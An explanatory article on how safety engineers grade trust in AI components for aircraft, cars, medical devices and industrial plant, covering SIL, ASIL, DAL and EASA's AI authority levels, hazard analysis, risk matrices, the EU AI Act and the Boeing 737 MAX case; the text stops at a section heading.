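# Trust levels and risk management for AI in safety-critical systems

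## What trust levels grade and why safety engineers use them

A trust level grades how far people may rely on a system, or part of it, for a stated use. Engineers who build aircraft, cars, medical devices and industrial plant have used such grades for decades, usually calling them integrity levels, assurance levels or software classes. They designed the grades for electronics and conventional software, in which programmers write the instructions. The same industries now want to use machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the numbers in a mathematical model until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Regulators and standards committees are working out how much of the older schemes still applies to components made this way.

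### Four questions about a runway detector

An aircraft's vision-based landing system uses camera images to work out where the runway is, adding to the guidance from satellite navigation and radio beams. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a typical design, in which a trained model is used only to find the runway in the image. A conventional program then tracks the runway's corners from frame to frame and estimates the aircraft's position. Separate flight controls keep the aircraft stable regardless of the camera system's output.

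To decide whether to trust the model, the engineers on such a project would need to know, among other things, how much harm a wrong answer could do. If the model places the runway fifty metres too far left on a clear day, a pilot who can see the runway ignores the error. During an automatic landing in fog, the same error could kill everyone on board. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm, in this case an aircraft near the ground and out of line with the runway without anyone knowing. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be, and *risk* combines severity with likelihood. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, and somebody has to accept or refuse it. Engineers use the hazard and its possible harm to derive the *required level*, which the component must meet before anyone may use it in that role.

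Safety engineers also need to know a design's *authority level*, which grades how much of the deciding and acting falls to the AI and how much to a person. Authority and required level are separate, but a change in one often changes the other. The avionics company Daedalean worked with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on EASA's own example of a visual landing system. Daedalean's early roadmap had the system first assist a pilot and later control the aircraft directly in an emergency landing. The company planned to certify the assistant at level C and direct control at level B, on aviation's scale from E up to A, the strictest. The system had to find the runway in both roles, but more depended on its answer when it controlled the aircraft.

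The technology itself also matters. A short program with a few dozen branches, a small network with three inputs and a network with millions of adjustable numbers might all do a job equally well in tests, but they differ in what an assessor can learn by inspecting them. Industrial standards have begun to address this. The draft third edition of the definitions in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), better known as IEC 61508, adds terms for classes of AI software technology.

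The *achieved level* is the trust level that the available evidence supports, such as test results, design records, reviews, and data about the training images. If it falls short of the required level, the engineers can gather more evidence, reduce the model's authority, or add a safeguard so that the model's errors matter less. They cannot ship the system anyway and call the model "trusted". Recording the two levels separately is useful in large part because it makes the gap between them hard to overlook.

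All these answers apply to a component in a particular use. The same runway detector would need no level in a computer game. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), two researchers in safety assurance, note that the US aviation regulator certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and assesses software as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. Their reason for raising this is that hazards lie in the surroundings on which a system acts, so a safety engineer learns little from being told that a model is "safe" unless those surroundings are named.

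### Trust and trustworthiness

The word "trust" can refer to an attitude that pilots, patients or passengers hold, or to trustworthiness, a property the system has regardless of how anyone feels about it. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, treat trustworthiness as the outcome of an objective assessment against suitable standards, and leave users' trust to psychology and the study of human factors. Users may trust a system more or less than its trustworthiness warrants. A crew may rely on a runway detector in weather nobody tested it for, or switch off a good one after a single false alarm. Chance and colleagues warn that such mismatches can have serious consequences.

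A trust level describes a component's trustworthiness, not how much people trust it. The required level is how trustworthy the component must be for its job, and the achieved level is how trustworthy the evidence shows it to be. A survey of pilots' confidence would change neither level, although it might well reveal a new hazard.

Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish how safe a system is from how confident the assessors are in that judgement. An assessor might claim that a dangerous failure is less likely than one in a billion per flight hour, and be 95% confident of the claim, which means expecting to be wrong about one time in twenty. A single letter or number on a scale combines the two, so components at the same level may have different mixtures of good performance and good evidence, and a reader cannot tell them apart from the level alone.

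### Random and systematic failure

Most of the older scales grade how carefully people developed a piece of software. They take this seemingly indirect approach to failure because equipment can fail in two distinct ways.

The ILO Encyclopaedia ties random hardware failures to physical faults such as wear and tear. A relay corrodes or a capacitor dries up, and nobody can predict when an individual part will fail. Across a large number of parts, though, the failure rate is steady enough to measure. If ten thousand relays run for a thousand hours each and ten fail, the estimate is one failure per million hours. An engineer can use that figure in a calculation, and can improve the result by fitting a second relay, since two separate relays seldom wear out in the same hour.

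Systematic failures come from mistakes in the specification or the design. A program that mishandles negative altitudes will fail every time it is used at an airport below sea level and work correctly everywhere else. The technical report ISO/TR 12489, as reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* entry, describes such failures as deterministic, meaning that they occur with a probability of 1 when certain conditions hold. Software does not wear out, so IEC 61508 counts every software failure as systematic. Running a second copy of the program does not help, because it contains the same mistake.

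Probability applies to software failures because, although a program's response to a given input may be fixed, the inputs reach it partly by chance. How often the faulty altitude program fails, for example, depends on how often the aircraft lands below sea level, which is a matter of statistics. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* therefore rejects some engineers' conclusion that probability has no place in the analysis of software.

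Software does have a failure rate, but people usually can't measure a sufficiently low one before the system enters service. For a function that works continuously, the strictest IEC 61508 level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in a hundred million hours, which is more than eleven thousand years. The numerical bands that Lundteigen and Rausand list in *Concepts and Requirements* therefore relate the levels to random hardware failures. IEC 61508 deliberately gives no probability for design mistakes. Instead, it uses a non-numerical grade of a component's suitability for a safety function at a given level, based largely on how people developed the component.

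### From rigour to confidence

Rigour here means how many checks are done during development, how strict they are, and how independent the checkers are. At a high level, the developer writes down each requirement, links every piece of the design to a requirement and every piece of code to the design, has other people review the links, and tests until all of the code has been run. At a low level, the developer may skip many of these steps.

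To get from there to a claim about safety takes two inferences. More rigorous development leaves fewer mistakes in the product, and a product with fewer mistakes fails less often. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) discuss this passage from few faults to rare failure in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Since a program without faults cannot fail through its design, the reasoning fits on one line:

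P(failure) = P(a fault is present) × P(failure, if a fault is present)

Suppose assessors are 99% sure that no dangerous fault remains in a landing program, and that any remaining fault would show itself in one landing out of ten thousand. The probability of failure in a given landing is then 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take millions of landings. Review provided much of the assurance by reducing the probability that a fault remains, which is why a standard can require more rigour where it cannot require a measured failure rate.

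The best support for the inference is aviation's record. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that software met its safety requirements, even though the verification methods are mostly code review, static analysis (automatic inspection of the code without running it) and testing. They trace the software-related accidents to the requirements themselves. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, on which a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down after a fault in a single sensor. The developers had not dealt with this hazard, and excellent code would not have prevented it.

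The record supports the package of activities as a whole, but engineers can't tell from it how much each one contributes or by what factor failures drop from one level to the next. The 99% in the example above is an expert's judgement that no experiment has measured. Engineers accept the inference because it has long worked for software that people specify in advance and can read afterwards.

### Why a trained model strains the inference

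A runway detector is not software of that kind. In 2019 two aviation standards bodies, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, set up a joint committee on AI, and in April 2021 the committee reported on whether the existing standards were adequate for AI. SAE International published the report as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and EUROCAE published it as *ER-022* (2021), both subtitled "Statement of Concerns". EUROCAE said the report's purpose was to find out "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used".

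SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a later presentation by the committee, summarizes the concerns by contrasting machine learning with conventional engineering. Machine learning starts from data rather than from knowledge that people have written down as requirements and models. People cannot directly understand the complex design of a trained model, whereas they design conventional software for others to read and audit. Nor can engineers trace the low-level design that a machine produces directly to a functional need, as they can with source code.

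Each contrast removes something the older checks relied on, starting with complete requirements. An engineer can specify exactly how a landing-gear controller should react to each switch. *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021), which presents the committee's work, gives the example of a pedestrian, whose appearance nobody can describe as completely. The training images supply part of the specification instead. If they include few wet runways at dusk, the specification has a gap that no reviewer will find by reading a requirements document.

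Neural networks also lack traceability. A reviewer who asks why a line of a conventional program exists can expect an answer. The equivalent in a neural network is one number among perhaps millions, and Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that people cannot interpret such numbers. They also discuss structural coverage, the share of the code that tests have run. Aviation software testers measure it because code that no test has reached may hide a mistake or serve no purpose. But every image that enters a neural network exercises all of its neurons to some degree, so a single test can score 100%, and the measure no longer separates thorough testing from poor testing.

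There are also too many possible inputs to list. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take more than 10^24,000 forms. Conventional programs often have too many inputs to list as well, but the branches in their code sort the inputs into groups that the program handles alike, so a tester can try each group and its edges. A network has no readable branches to supply such groups, and it may give different answers for two photographs that look the same to a person.

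Under the formula, rigour can do less to lower the probability of failure. Nobody expects a runway detector to be free of errors. If it misses the runway on one approach in a thousand, the first factor is effectively 1, and the probability of failure is the error rate. The SAE and EUROCAE presentation reflects this when it equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. Somebody then has to measure how often the component fails, which is the problem that grading rigour was meant to avoid.

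A model's error rate also differs from a relay's failure rate because the model's errors are systematic, not random. Once training ends and the model's parameters are fixed, the same image always gives the same answer. A measured rate of one miss in a thousand depends on the test images as well as the model, and the rate could be far higher over a snow-covered airfield that the test set left out.

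Careful work can still remove ordinary mistakes, such as mislabelled images and faulty conversion of the model to the aircraft's computer. Learning assurance, aviation's term for planned checks on the data, the training and the finished model, builds on this. Other researchers are trying to make the model's internal workings readable. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) takes a network that locates runways and breaks its internal signals into parts that people can interpret, to show that its answers depend more on the content of the scene than on its visual style. The study provides initial evidence for one model, and it starts from the premise that the technical means of meeting EASA's guidance are still an open problem. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that testing a model from outside is enough, because in their view it yields very low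 confidence. They would rather surround the model with simpler components that engineers can verify.

### The main scales

The scales below were developed separately, and their levels have no fixed equivalents. For example, A is the strictest grade in aviation but the mildest for cars and medical software. The first four scales are based on the harm a failure could do, so they are used to set the level a system must meet. EASA's AI levels describe how much authority the AI has, and a high level does not indicate quality.

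| Scale | Field | Steps, lowest to highest | What it grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety integrity level (SIL) | Industrial control and protection systems, IEC 61508 | 1 to 4 | How dependably a safety function must work |
| Automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) | Road vehicles, ISO 26262 | A to D | How strict the safety measures against a hazard in a car must be |
| Development assurance level (DAL) | Civil aircraft | E to A | How rigorous development must be, given the worst effect of a failure |
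| Software safety class | Medical device software, IEC 62304 | A to C | How serious an injury the software could contribute to |
| EASA AI level | AI in aviation | 1A to 3B | How much authority the AI has in relation to people |

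## Setting the required level from the hazard

Engineers usually set the required level early in a project, before the component exists. They go through what the system is meant to do, work out how it could go wrong, and judge how much harm would follow. The aviation, process and car industries each convert that judgement into a level differently. They differ most on whether the level should be lower when the situation is rare or a person can react quickly.

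### Aviation: from severity to assurance level

Aircraft developers begin with a *functional hazard assessment*, a systematic search for the ways in which each function could fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advises them to do it early and update it as the design develops. They examine the functions of the whole aircraft, then those of each system, and consider both loss and malfunction. For a landing system, one *failure condition* is giving no runway position. Another is giving a wrong position that looks right, which is usually worse because a crew can at least respond to a blank display. The system's technology makes no difference at this stage, because a wrong position is equally dangerous whether it comes from a neural network or a radio receiver.

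The developers then consider how each failure condition would affect the aircraft, its crew and the other people on board, and put it in one of five severity classes. They must also consider combinations of failures, since failures that are minor or major on their own can be catastrophic together.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
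| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | About 10^-3 or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margin or more work, possibly injuries | About 10^-5 or less | C |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 10^-7 or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10^-9 or less | A |

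Under *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), the latest revision of SAE's industry guideline, the class directly determines the development assurance level (DAL). The probability target applies to random failures, while the DAL letter sets how rigorously developers must look for design mistakes. Under the FAA's *AC 20-174* (2011), the manufacturer proposes levels for functions and for the hardware and software items that carry them out, and justifies those levels in its certification plan.

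The FAA traces the figure of one in a billion per flight hour to the British regulator's work on Concorde in the 1960s. The regulator took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a limit of one system-caused accident per ten million hours. It then assumed, for convenience, that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one per billion hours for each. The FAA keeps the number because aircraft designed to it have had an acceptable safety record, but warns that it is not a target for the accident rate.

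A low failure probability isn't enough by itself either. Aviation rules normally forbid a design in which one failure alone can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

### Industry: from tolerable risk to SIL

The levels in IEC 61508 apply to *safety functions*, which often exist to reduce a risk that the plant already poses. A typical one is a trip that shuts off the feed when the pressure in a reactor climbs too high. Engineers estimate how often an accident would happen without the trip and decide how often they could tolerate one, and the trip must reduce the first frequency to the second.

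Suppose the vessel would burst once in ten years without a trip, and the company will tolerate one burst in 50,000 years. The trip may then fail on no more than one demand in 5,000, a probability of 0.0002, which falls in the band for SIL 3. If the vessel also has a relief valve that prevents nine bursts out of ten, and nothing that disables the trip would also disable the valve, the trip may fail on up to one demand in 500, which falls in the band for SIL 2.

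| Level | Low demand: average probability of failing when needed | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

The low-demand column is for functions that the plant needs no more than once a year. A function that operates more often, or continuously, needs the other column, because its failure can lead to an accident almost at once. If a controller held the pressure down continuously, and any dangerous failure of the controller burst the vessel, the company's limit of one burst in 50,000 years would apply to the controller itself. That limit is about 2.3 × 10^-9 failures per hour, or SIL 4. The vessel and the tolerance are the same, but the equipment must meet a stricter requirement, and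 most engineers would redesign the plant rather than try to meet it.

This method needs figures that engineers often lack. IEC 61508 therefore also describes a *risk graph*, a decision tree in which engineers rate the consequence, how often people are in the danger zone, whether they could escape, and how likely the event is.

### Cars: severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 uses much the same criteria. It assesses each *hazardous event*, a hazard combined with a driving situation, because losing the brakes in a garage poses a different risk from losing them on a mountain road. Engineers rate each event on three factors.

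| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare situations | At least 99% of drivers or other road users could avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Less than 1% of driving time | At least 90% could avoid it |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or death | 1% to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% could avoid it |
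| 4 | (no such class) | More than 10% of driving time | (no such class) |

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). The part for the worst severity, S3, is shown below. QM means ordinary quality management, with no ASIL.

| S3 with | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

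Every entry drops by one step for S2 and by two for S1. The table is equivalent to adding the class numbers: a total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM. Adding makes some sense because each step in the exposure and controllability classes represents roughly a factor of ten, so adding their class numbers is like multiplying the two probabilities. Severity has no such unit, and its inclusion in the sum rests on the committee's judgement.

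#### Braking for an obstacle that isn't there

A car's automatic emergency brake relies on a model that processes camera images. On a motorway at 120 km/h, the model wrongly classifies the shadow of a bridge as a stationary vehicle ahead, and the car brakes as hard as it can. Another car is following one second behind, a gap of about 33 metres.

*Severity.* Full braking slows the car by about 9 metres per second every second. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the front car will by then be travelling 13.5 metres per second slower than the rear car. The gap is too short to prevent a collision, and the rear car hits the front car at a closing speed of nearly 50 km/h. Such a collision can kill, especially if the vehicle behind is a lorry, so S3 is a reasonable rating, though some engineers would argue for S2.

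*Exposure.* Many people spend more than a tenth of their driving time on motorways, but having another vehicle only a second behind is less common. Suppose this happens for 5% of driving time, which gives E3.

*Controllability.* Avoiding the collision is mainly up to the driver behind, who cannot do so by braking and might not have a free lane to steer into. Fewer than 90% of drivers would avoid it, so the rating is C3.

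S3, E3 and C3 add up to 9, which corresponds to ASIL C in the table. The level applies to a *safety goal*, here that the car must not brake hard without cause. The camera model inherits that level unless the designers split the requirement between components, which they may do under conditions discussed with the other safeguards.

Now suppose the engineers limit automatic braking at motorway speed to 3 metres per second per second. After the same 1.5 seconds, the front car is only 4.5 metres per second slower and still 30 metres away, and the driver behind can avoid hitting it by braking slightly harder than it does. If at least 90% of drivers would do so, controllability improves to C2 and the required level falls to ASIL B. If at least 99% would, controllability improves to C1 and the level falls to ASIL A. Severity stays at S3 because a driver who is looking at a phone could still hit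 the car at speed. The limit lowers the required level without making the camera model any less error-prone, and it also makes the car brake less hard for real obstacles.

Greater exposure can raise the required level. If the manufacturer sells the original design for long-distance commuting on crowded motorways, and another vehicle follows closely for 15% of the driving time, exposure rises from E3 to E4 and the safety goal moves up to ASIL D.

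ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a damaged camera or a software fault. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers errors made by a working network, such as mistaking a shadow for a lorry. Engineers can start from the same hazard analysis for both, since the driver behind has the same 33 metres in either case.

### Counting on a person to react

Severity alone would put almost every fault in a car's steering, braking or engine control at the top level, because nearly all of them can kill at 130 km/h. Many of the same faults are harmless in a car park or easily corrected on an empty road. Engineers use exposure and controllability to distinguish these cases and decide where to focus their effort.

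Aviation has less use for an exposure rating because every flight includes a take-off and a landing, and an aircraft in trouble cannot simply stop. The DAL does not account for exposure. The FAA does allow for it in the probability calculation, but a failure that matters only during landing, for example, must meet the target during landing. Developers may not average the risk over the hours of cruise.

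Aviation does take human reactions into account, through the severity class. Developers may choose a milder rating if the crew can notice the failure and respond to it. Car engineers give drivers partial credit, on a scale from C1 to C3, but the FAA considers it unfeasible to put a probability on crew error, so crews get either full credit or none. The analysis may treat their response as successful if they would recognise the warning and the response would not overload them.

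Driverless cars lose most of the credit for controllability. Suppose the camera model misses a pedestrian in a town, the opposite fault to phantom braking. If the car has an attentive driver, engineers might rate the event S3, E4 and C2, because most drivers would see the pedestrian and brake. That gives ASIL C. Without a driver, nobody in the car can brake. The pedestrian might still jump clear, so some controllability remains, but C3 is the natural rating and the level rises to ASIL D. C1 and C2 ratings become hard to justify for other hazards too. The ASIL then depends on severity and exposure, which is closer to how aviation sets its levels.

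### A hazard rated too low: the Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX function that pushed the nose down after a sensor fault, was conventional software with a few fixed rules, not AI. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, it read one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the air meets the wing. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to lower the nose. If a pilot trimmed the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again after five seconds.

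Boeing's functional hazard assessment classed an unwanted activation as "major" in the normal range of flight. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) linked that rating to Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed they would notice the trim wheel turning or the nose dropping, hold the aircraft level with the ordinary controls, trim away the remaining force, and follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser if the movement continued. Boeing had test pilots try this in a simulator, but the simulator produced the stabiliser movement directly, without the sensor fault behind it. The test pilots therefore never faced the shaking control column or the airspeed and altitude warnings that a false sensor reading would also set off.

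Indonesia's accident investigators, KNKT, found that the "major" rating did not require Boeing to do two detailed analyses that a hazardous or catastrophic rating would have required. One traces the effects of each part's failure, and the other traces an accident back to its possible causes. The rating also did not require Boeing to give MCAS a second sensor input. Had Boeing classed the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have excluded the design from the start.

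On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with one sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS lowered the nose more than twenty times in about the last six minutes, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed after a similar false reading, killing 157 people. The Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight, but the pilots eventually switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. Boeing's assumption therefore had some basis, but that crew needed several MCAS activations to find the solution, and Boeing's analysis did not allow for crews who didn't find it.

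The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of international regulators, examined the origin of the assumption about reaction times. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that FAA guidance told test pilots to wait three seconds after recognising a malfunction before responding, and that analysts often allowed one second for the recognition. Boeing used the resulting four seconds as a design assumption. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser would move only a little over one degree in that time. The panel found no studies to support the figures, but it did find a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

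The panel also found that Boeing had treated repeated MCAS activations as no worse than one, since the crew would restore the trim each time, and had not updated the safety assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds. The regulators had the impression that Boeing's hazard reports documented a design already settled rather than guiding it. Boeing had rated an MCAS failure outside the normal flight range as hazardous. It met the target of 10^-7 for such a failure partly by counting a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions, which allowed the system itself to fail as often as 10^-4. In effect, Boeing relaxed the requirement because exposure was rare, as car makers do. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests.

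It recommended that the FAA re-examine every "major" hazard whose main safeguard is the crew, to see whether any could be catastrophic. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA now advises developers who rely on crew action to also consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all. The same check would suit a camera model whose required level depends on a driver or pilot catching its errors.

### The trouble with risk matrices

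Tables that combine a class of severity with a class of probability are known as risk matrices, and the ASIL table is a matrix with a third dimension. Risk analysts have criticised them for years. The best-known statement of the case is Louis Anthony Cox's 2008 paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*

Risk classification schemes use coarse classes. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) reproduces the schemes used by the US military and NASA. The military's scheme rates both one death and three hundred deaths as "catastrophic". NASA's lowest probability class runs from just above zero to 20%, so it includes both one-in-a-million and one-in-six events. Small differences near a class boundary can also change the required level. Under ISO 26262, increasing a situation's share of driving time from 9.9% to 10.1% can raise the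 requirement from ASIL C to ASIL D, although nobody can estimate driving habits that precisely.

Coarse classes can also put risks in the wrong order. Take two hazards in a car, both of severity S3:

| | Share of driving time | Drivers who fail to avoid harm | Product | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard 1 | 1.1% (E3) | 11% (C3) | 0.12% | C |
| Hazard 2 | 9% (E3) | 9% (C2) | 0.81% | B |

If both faults are equally likely, Hazard 2 will hurt people nearly seven times as often, yet the developers must treat Hazard 1 more strictly. This happens because the two hazards fall in the same exposure class despite a large difference in exposure, while a small difference in controllability puts them in different controllability classes.

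Defenders of the scales reply that the levels were meant to prioritize engineering effort, not to measure risk. To decide where to require independent review and where a lighter check is enough, a developer needs a ranking that gets the big differences right, before there is data for anything better. The FAA acknowledges that classifying failure conditions is "necessarily qualitative". If a ranking reverses B and C, some effort is misplaced, and engineers can guard against this by choosing the stricter class when a rating falls near a boundary.

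The reply is convincing as long as people use the levels that way. It fails when somebody averages ASILs across a vehicle or presents a completed matrix as proof that the risk is acceptable. Even when people use the levels correctly, a bad input can produce a wrong rating. Finer classes would not have corrected the 737 MAX's rating, which was wrong because Boeing's assumptions about pilots were wrong.

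Some schemes consider a factor besides severity and probability. The US military, for example, also grades software by how much control it has over the system, which is a form of authority level.

### The EU AI Act's single high-risk class

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has no comparable grades for high-risk systems. It prohibits a few practices, imposes disclosure duties on some other uses, and places the AI systems that it treats as serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights in one *high-risk* class. Software that ranks job applicants and the safety component of a lift are both in this class and must meet the same list of requirements, on matters such as data governance, documentation, human oversight and robustness. Providers can fit their measures to the system's purpose, but the Act has no scale, such as A to D, that specifies how much more evidence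 the lift component needs than the recruitment software. The Act establishes who has these duties, and engineers still need a SIL, an ASIL or a DAL to determine how much rigour a particular hazard calls for.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. Most were due to start in August 2026 or August 2027, but the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed a delay because the technical standards were not ready and member states had been slow to appoint the responsible authorities. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (*National Law Review*, July 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, including recruitment and safety components in gas, water and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

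The Act as passed in 2024 divides those products into two groups and places medical devices in Section A of its first annex, where its requirements apply directly. A manufacturer has to meet them alongside medical-device law if the AI is the device or a safety component of it and the device needs an outside body's approval, which depends on its medical risk class.

Aircraft and cars are in Section B, so most of the Act does not apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under each sector's existing laws. For aircraft, these are the regulation under which EASA works, and for cars, the rules on type approval, by which an authority approves a vehicle model before it goes on sale. The developers of a runway detector will therefore have to meet the Act's requirements only in whatever form the aviation rules give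 them.

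## Grading how much authority the AI has

A runway detector that draws an outline on a pilot's display has less authority than one that steers the aircraft, even if both use the same trained model. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of authority to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment and that Parasuraman and colleagues later refined.

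EASA based its AI levels on the work of Parasuraman's group, which divides a task into four stages that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. In a landing, the stages could be taking the camera image, locating the runway, deciding whether to land, and moving the controls.

### EASA's levels and the tests between them

EASA set out levels 1A to 3B in March 2024, in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. The scale that EASA (2026) presented to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific in September 2026 also has a Level 0. The examples below for levels 1B to 3A are EASA's.

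| Level | What the AI does | Authority left to the user | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | No direct user | A model sorts engine recordings for an archive |
| 1A | Adds to what a person sees or understands | Full | A model outlines the runway on the pilot's display |
| 1B | Helps a person choose between options | Full | A system suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
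| 2A | Acts, and may decide, under a person's direction | Full | A system continues an automatic landing or breaks it off, and the pilot can overrule it |
| 2B | Makes some decisions with relative independence and shares tasks with a person | Partial | A virtual co-pilot works with a reduced crew |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person able to step in after an alert | Limited | One operator supervises a fleet of drones and can end a flight |
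| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody able to override it | None | A delivery drone flies unsupervised |

An AI system is Level 1 rather than Level 0 if somebody uses it directly. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's newest draft, describes this as the only difference between the levels, since the AI makes no decisions at either.

An aid moves from 1A to 1B when it helps someone choose a course of action, even if the choice is only whether to accept or correct a single suggestion. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes FOR-DEC AI, a system that helps crews compare options and notice what is uncertain. It would belong at 1B under EASA's test because it supports the choice but the pilot still makes it.

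At Level 2A, the system can select and carry out actions itself. EASA also puts a system at 2A if the pilot decides and the system carries out the decision, for example by setting up the aircraft for an approach. The 2024 text is not quite consistent, because one of its notes also allows some automatic action at Level 1. The rule for a developer who is unsure is to assume the higher level.

EASA distinguishes 2A from 2B by authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The user can cross-check every decision at 2A, while at 2B the system makes some decisions without waiting for that check and can redistribute tasks with the user as the situation changes. The user must still be able to intervene in every action and remains accountable for the operation.

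That ability to intervene in everything ends at Level 3. A 3A supervisor can override the system only where safety or security requires it, normally after an alert, and at 3B no one can override it. EASA has acknowledged that Level 3 raises separate questions about who is accountable. In Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, EASA's Guillaume Soudain describes full human oversight of the design phase as mandatory at every level, which includes systems with no supervisor in flight.

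Guidance for Level 3 is still at an early stage. EASA (2026) released the draft third issue of its concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft covers operations in which the user is remote or absent. According to the blog post, it also introduces "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the monitoring that a person would otherwise do. Binding rules are further behind. EASA's first proposal for them, from November 2025, covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them. Ryan reports that, as of September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to the public comments on that proposal.

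EASA tells developers to classify a system by the whole task it shares with its user, such as landing the aircraft. If they divided the task into small functions, they would find some that pilots were never meant to supervise, and would rate the system too high. A system that meets the criteria for several levels is assigned the highest one throughout its operation, so an assistant that flies the approach by itself but only gives advice during taxiing is Level 2 during taxiing too.

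### A modest aid can still be critical

Even a Level 1A application can be safety-critical, as EASA notes in its 2024 paper, which describes the AI level as "rather independent" of how critical the application is. Two pairs of invented examples show why.

| | Little harm possible | Great harm possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Level 1A** | A model marks possible scratches in photographs of cabin panels | A model marks possible cracks in X-rays of turbine discs |
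| **Level 3B** | A small drone counts spare parts in a locked, empty warehouse | A cargo drone flies over a city |

In both Level 1A examples, an inspector looks at the images and makes every decision. A missed scratch spoils the look of the cabin, but a missed crack could let a disc break apart in flight. The warehouse drone has far more authority than the X-ray aid, but the X-ray aid has the higher required level because the worst the drone is likely to do is miscount the parts and break a propeller.

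The scales affect each other, since removing the person who could correct an error may raise the required level, as it does for driverless cars. EASA considers extra safeguards more likely to be needed as either the AI level or the criticality rises, and it uses both to decide which objectives a developer must meet. But the AI level can't be worked out from the criticality, or the criticality from the AI level. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) proposes its own grades for the use of AI in engineering work and gives no conversion to EASA's levels, explaining that the two measure different things.

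How far people rely on an output also matters, and the authority level doesn't fully capture it. EASA wrote in its September 2026 paper that a tool may need no qualification (a formal demonstration that it is fit for its use) if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes HaGen, a tool that uses a language model to suggest combinations of hazards, and classifies it as Level 1A because an analyst reviews every suggestion before it enters any certification document. If busy analysts began to approve the suggestions unread, HaGen would still be classified as Level 1A, even though people would be relying on it much more.

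### The US military's combined grade

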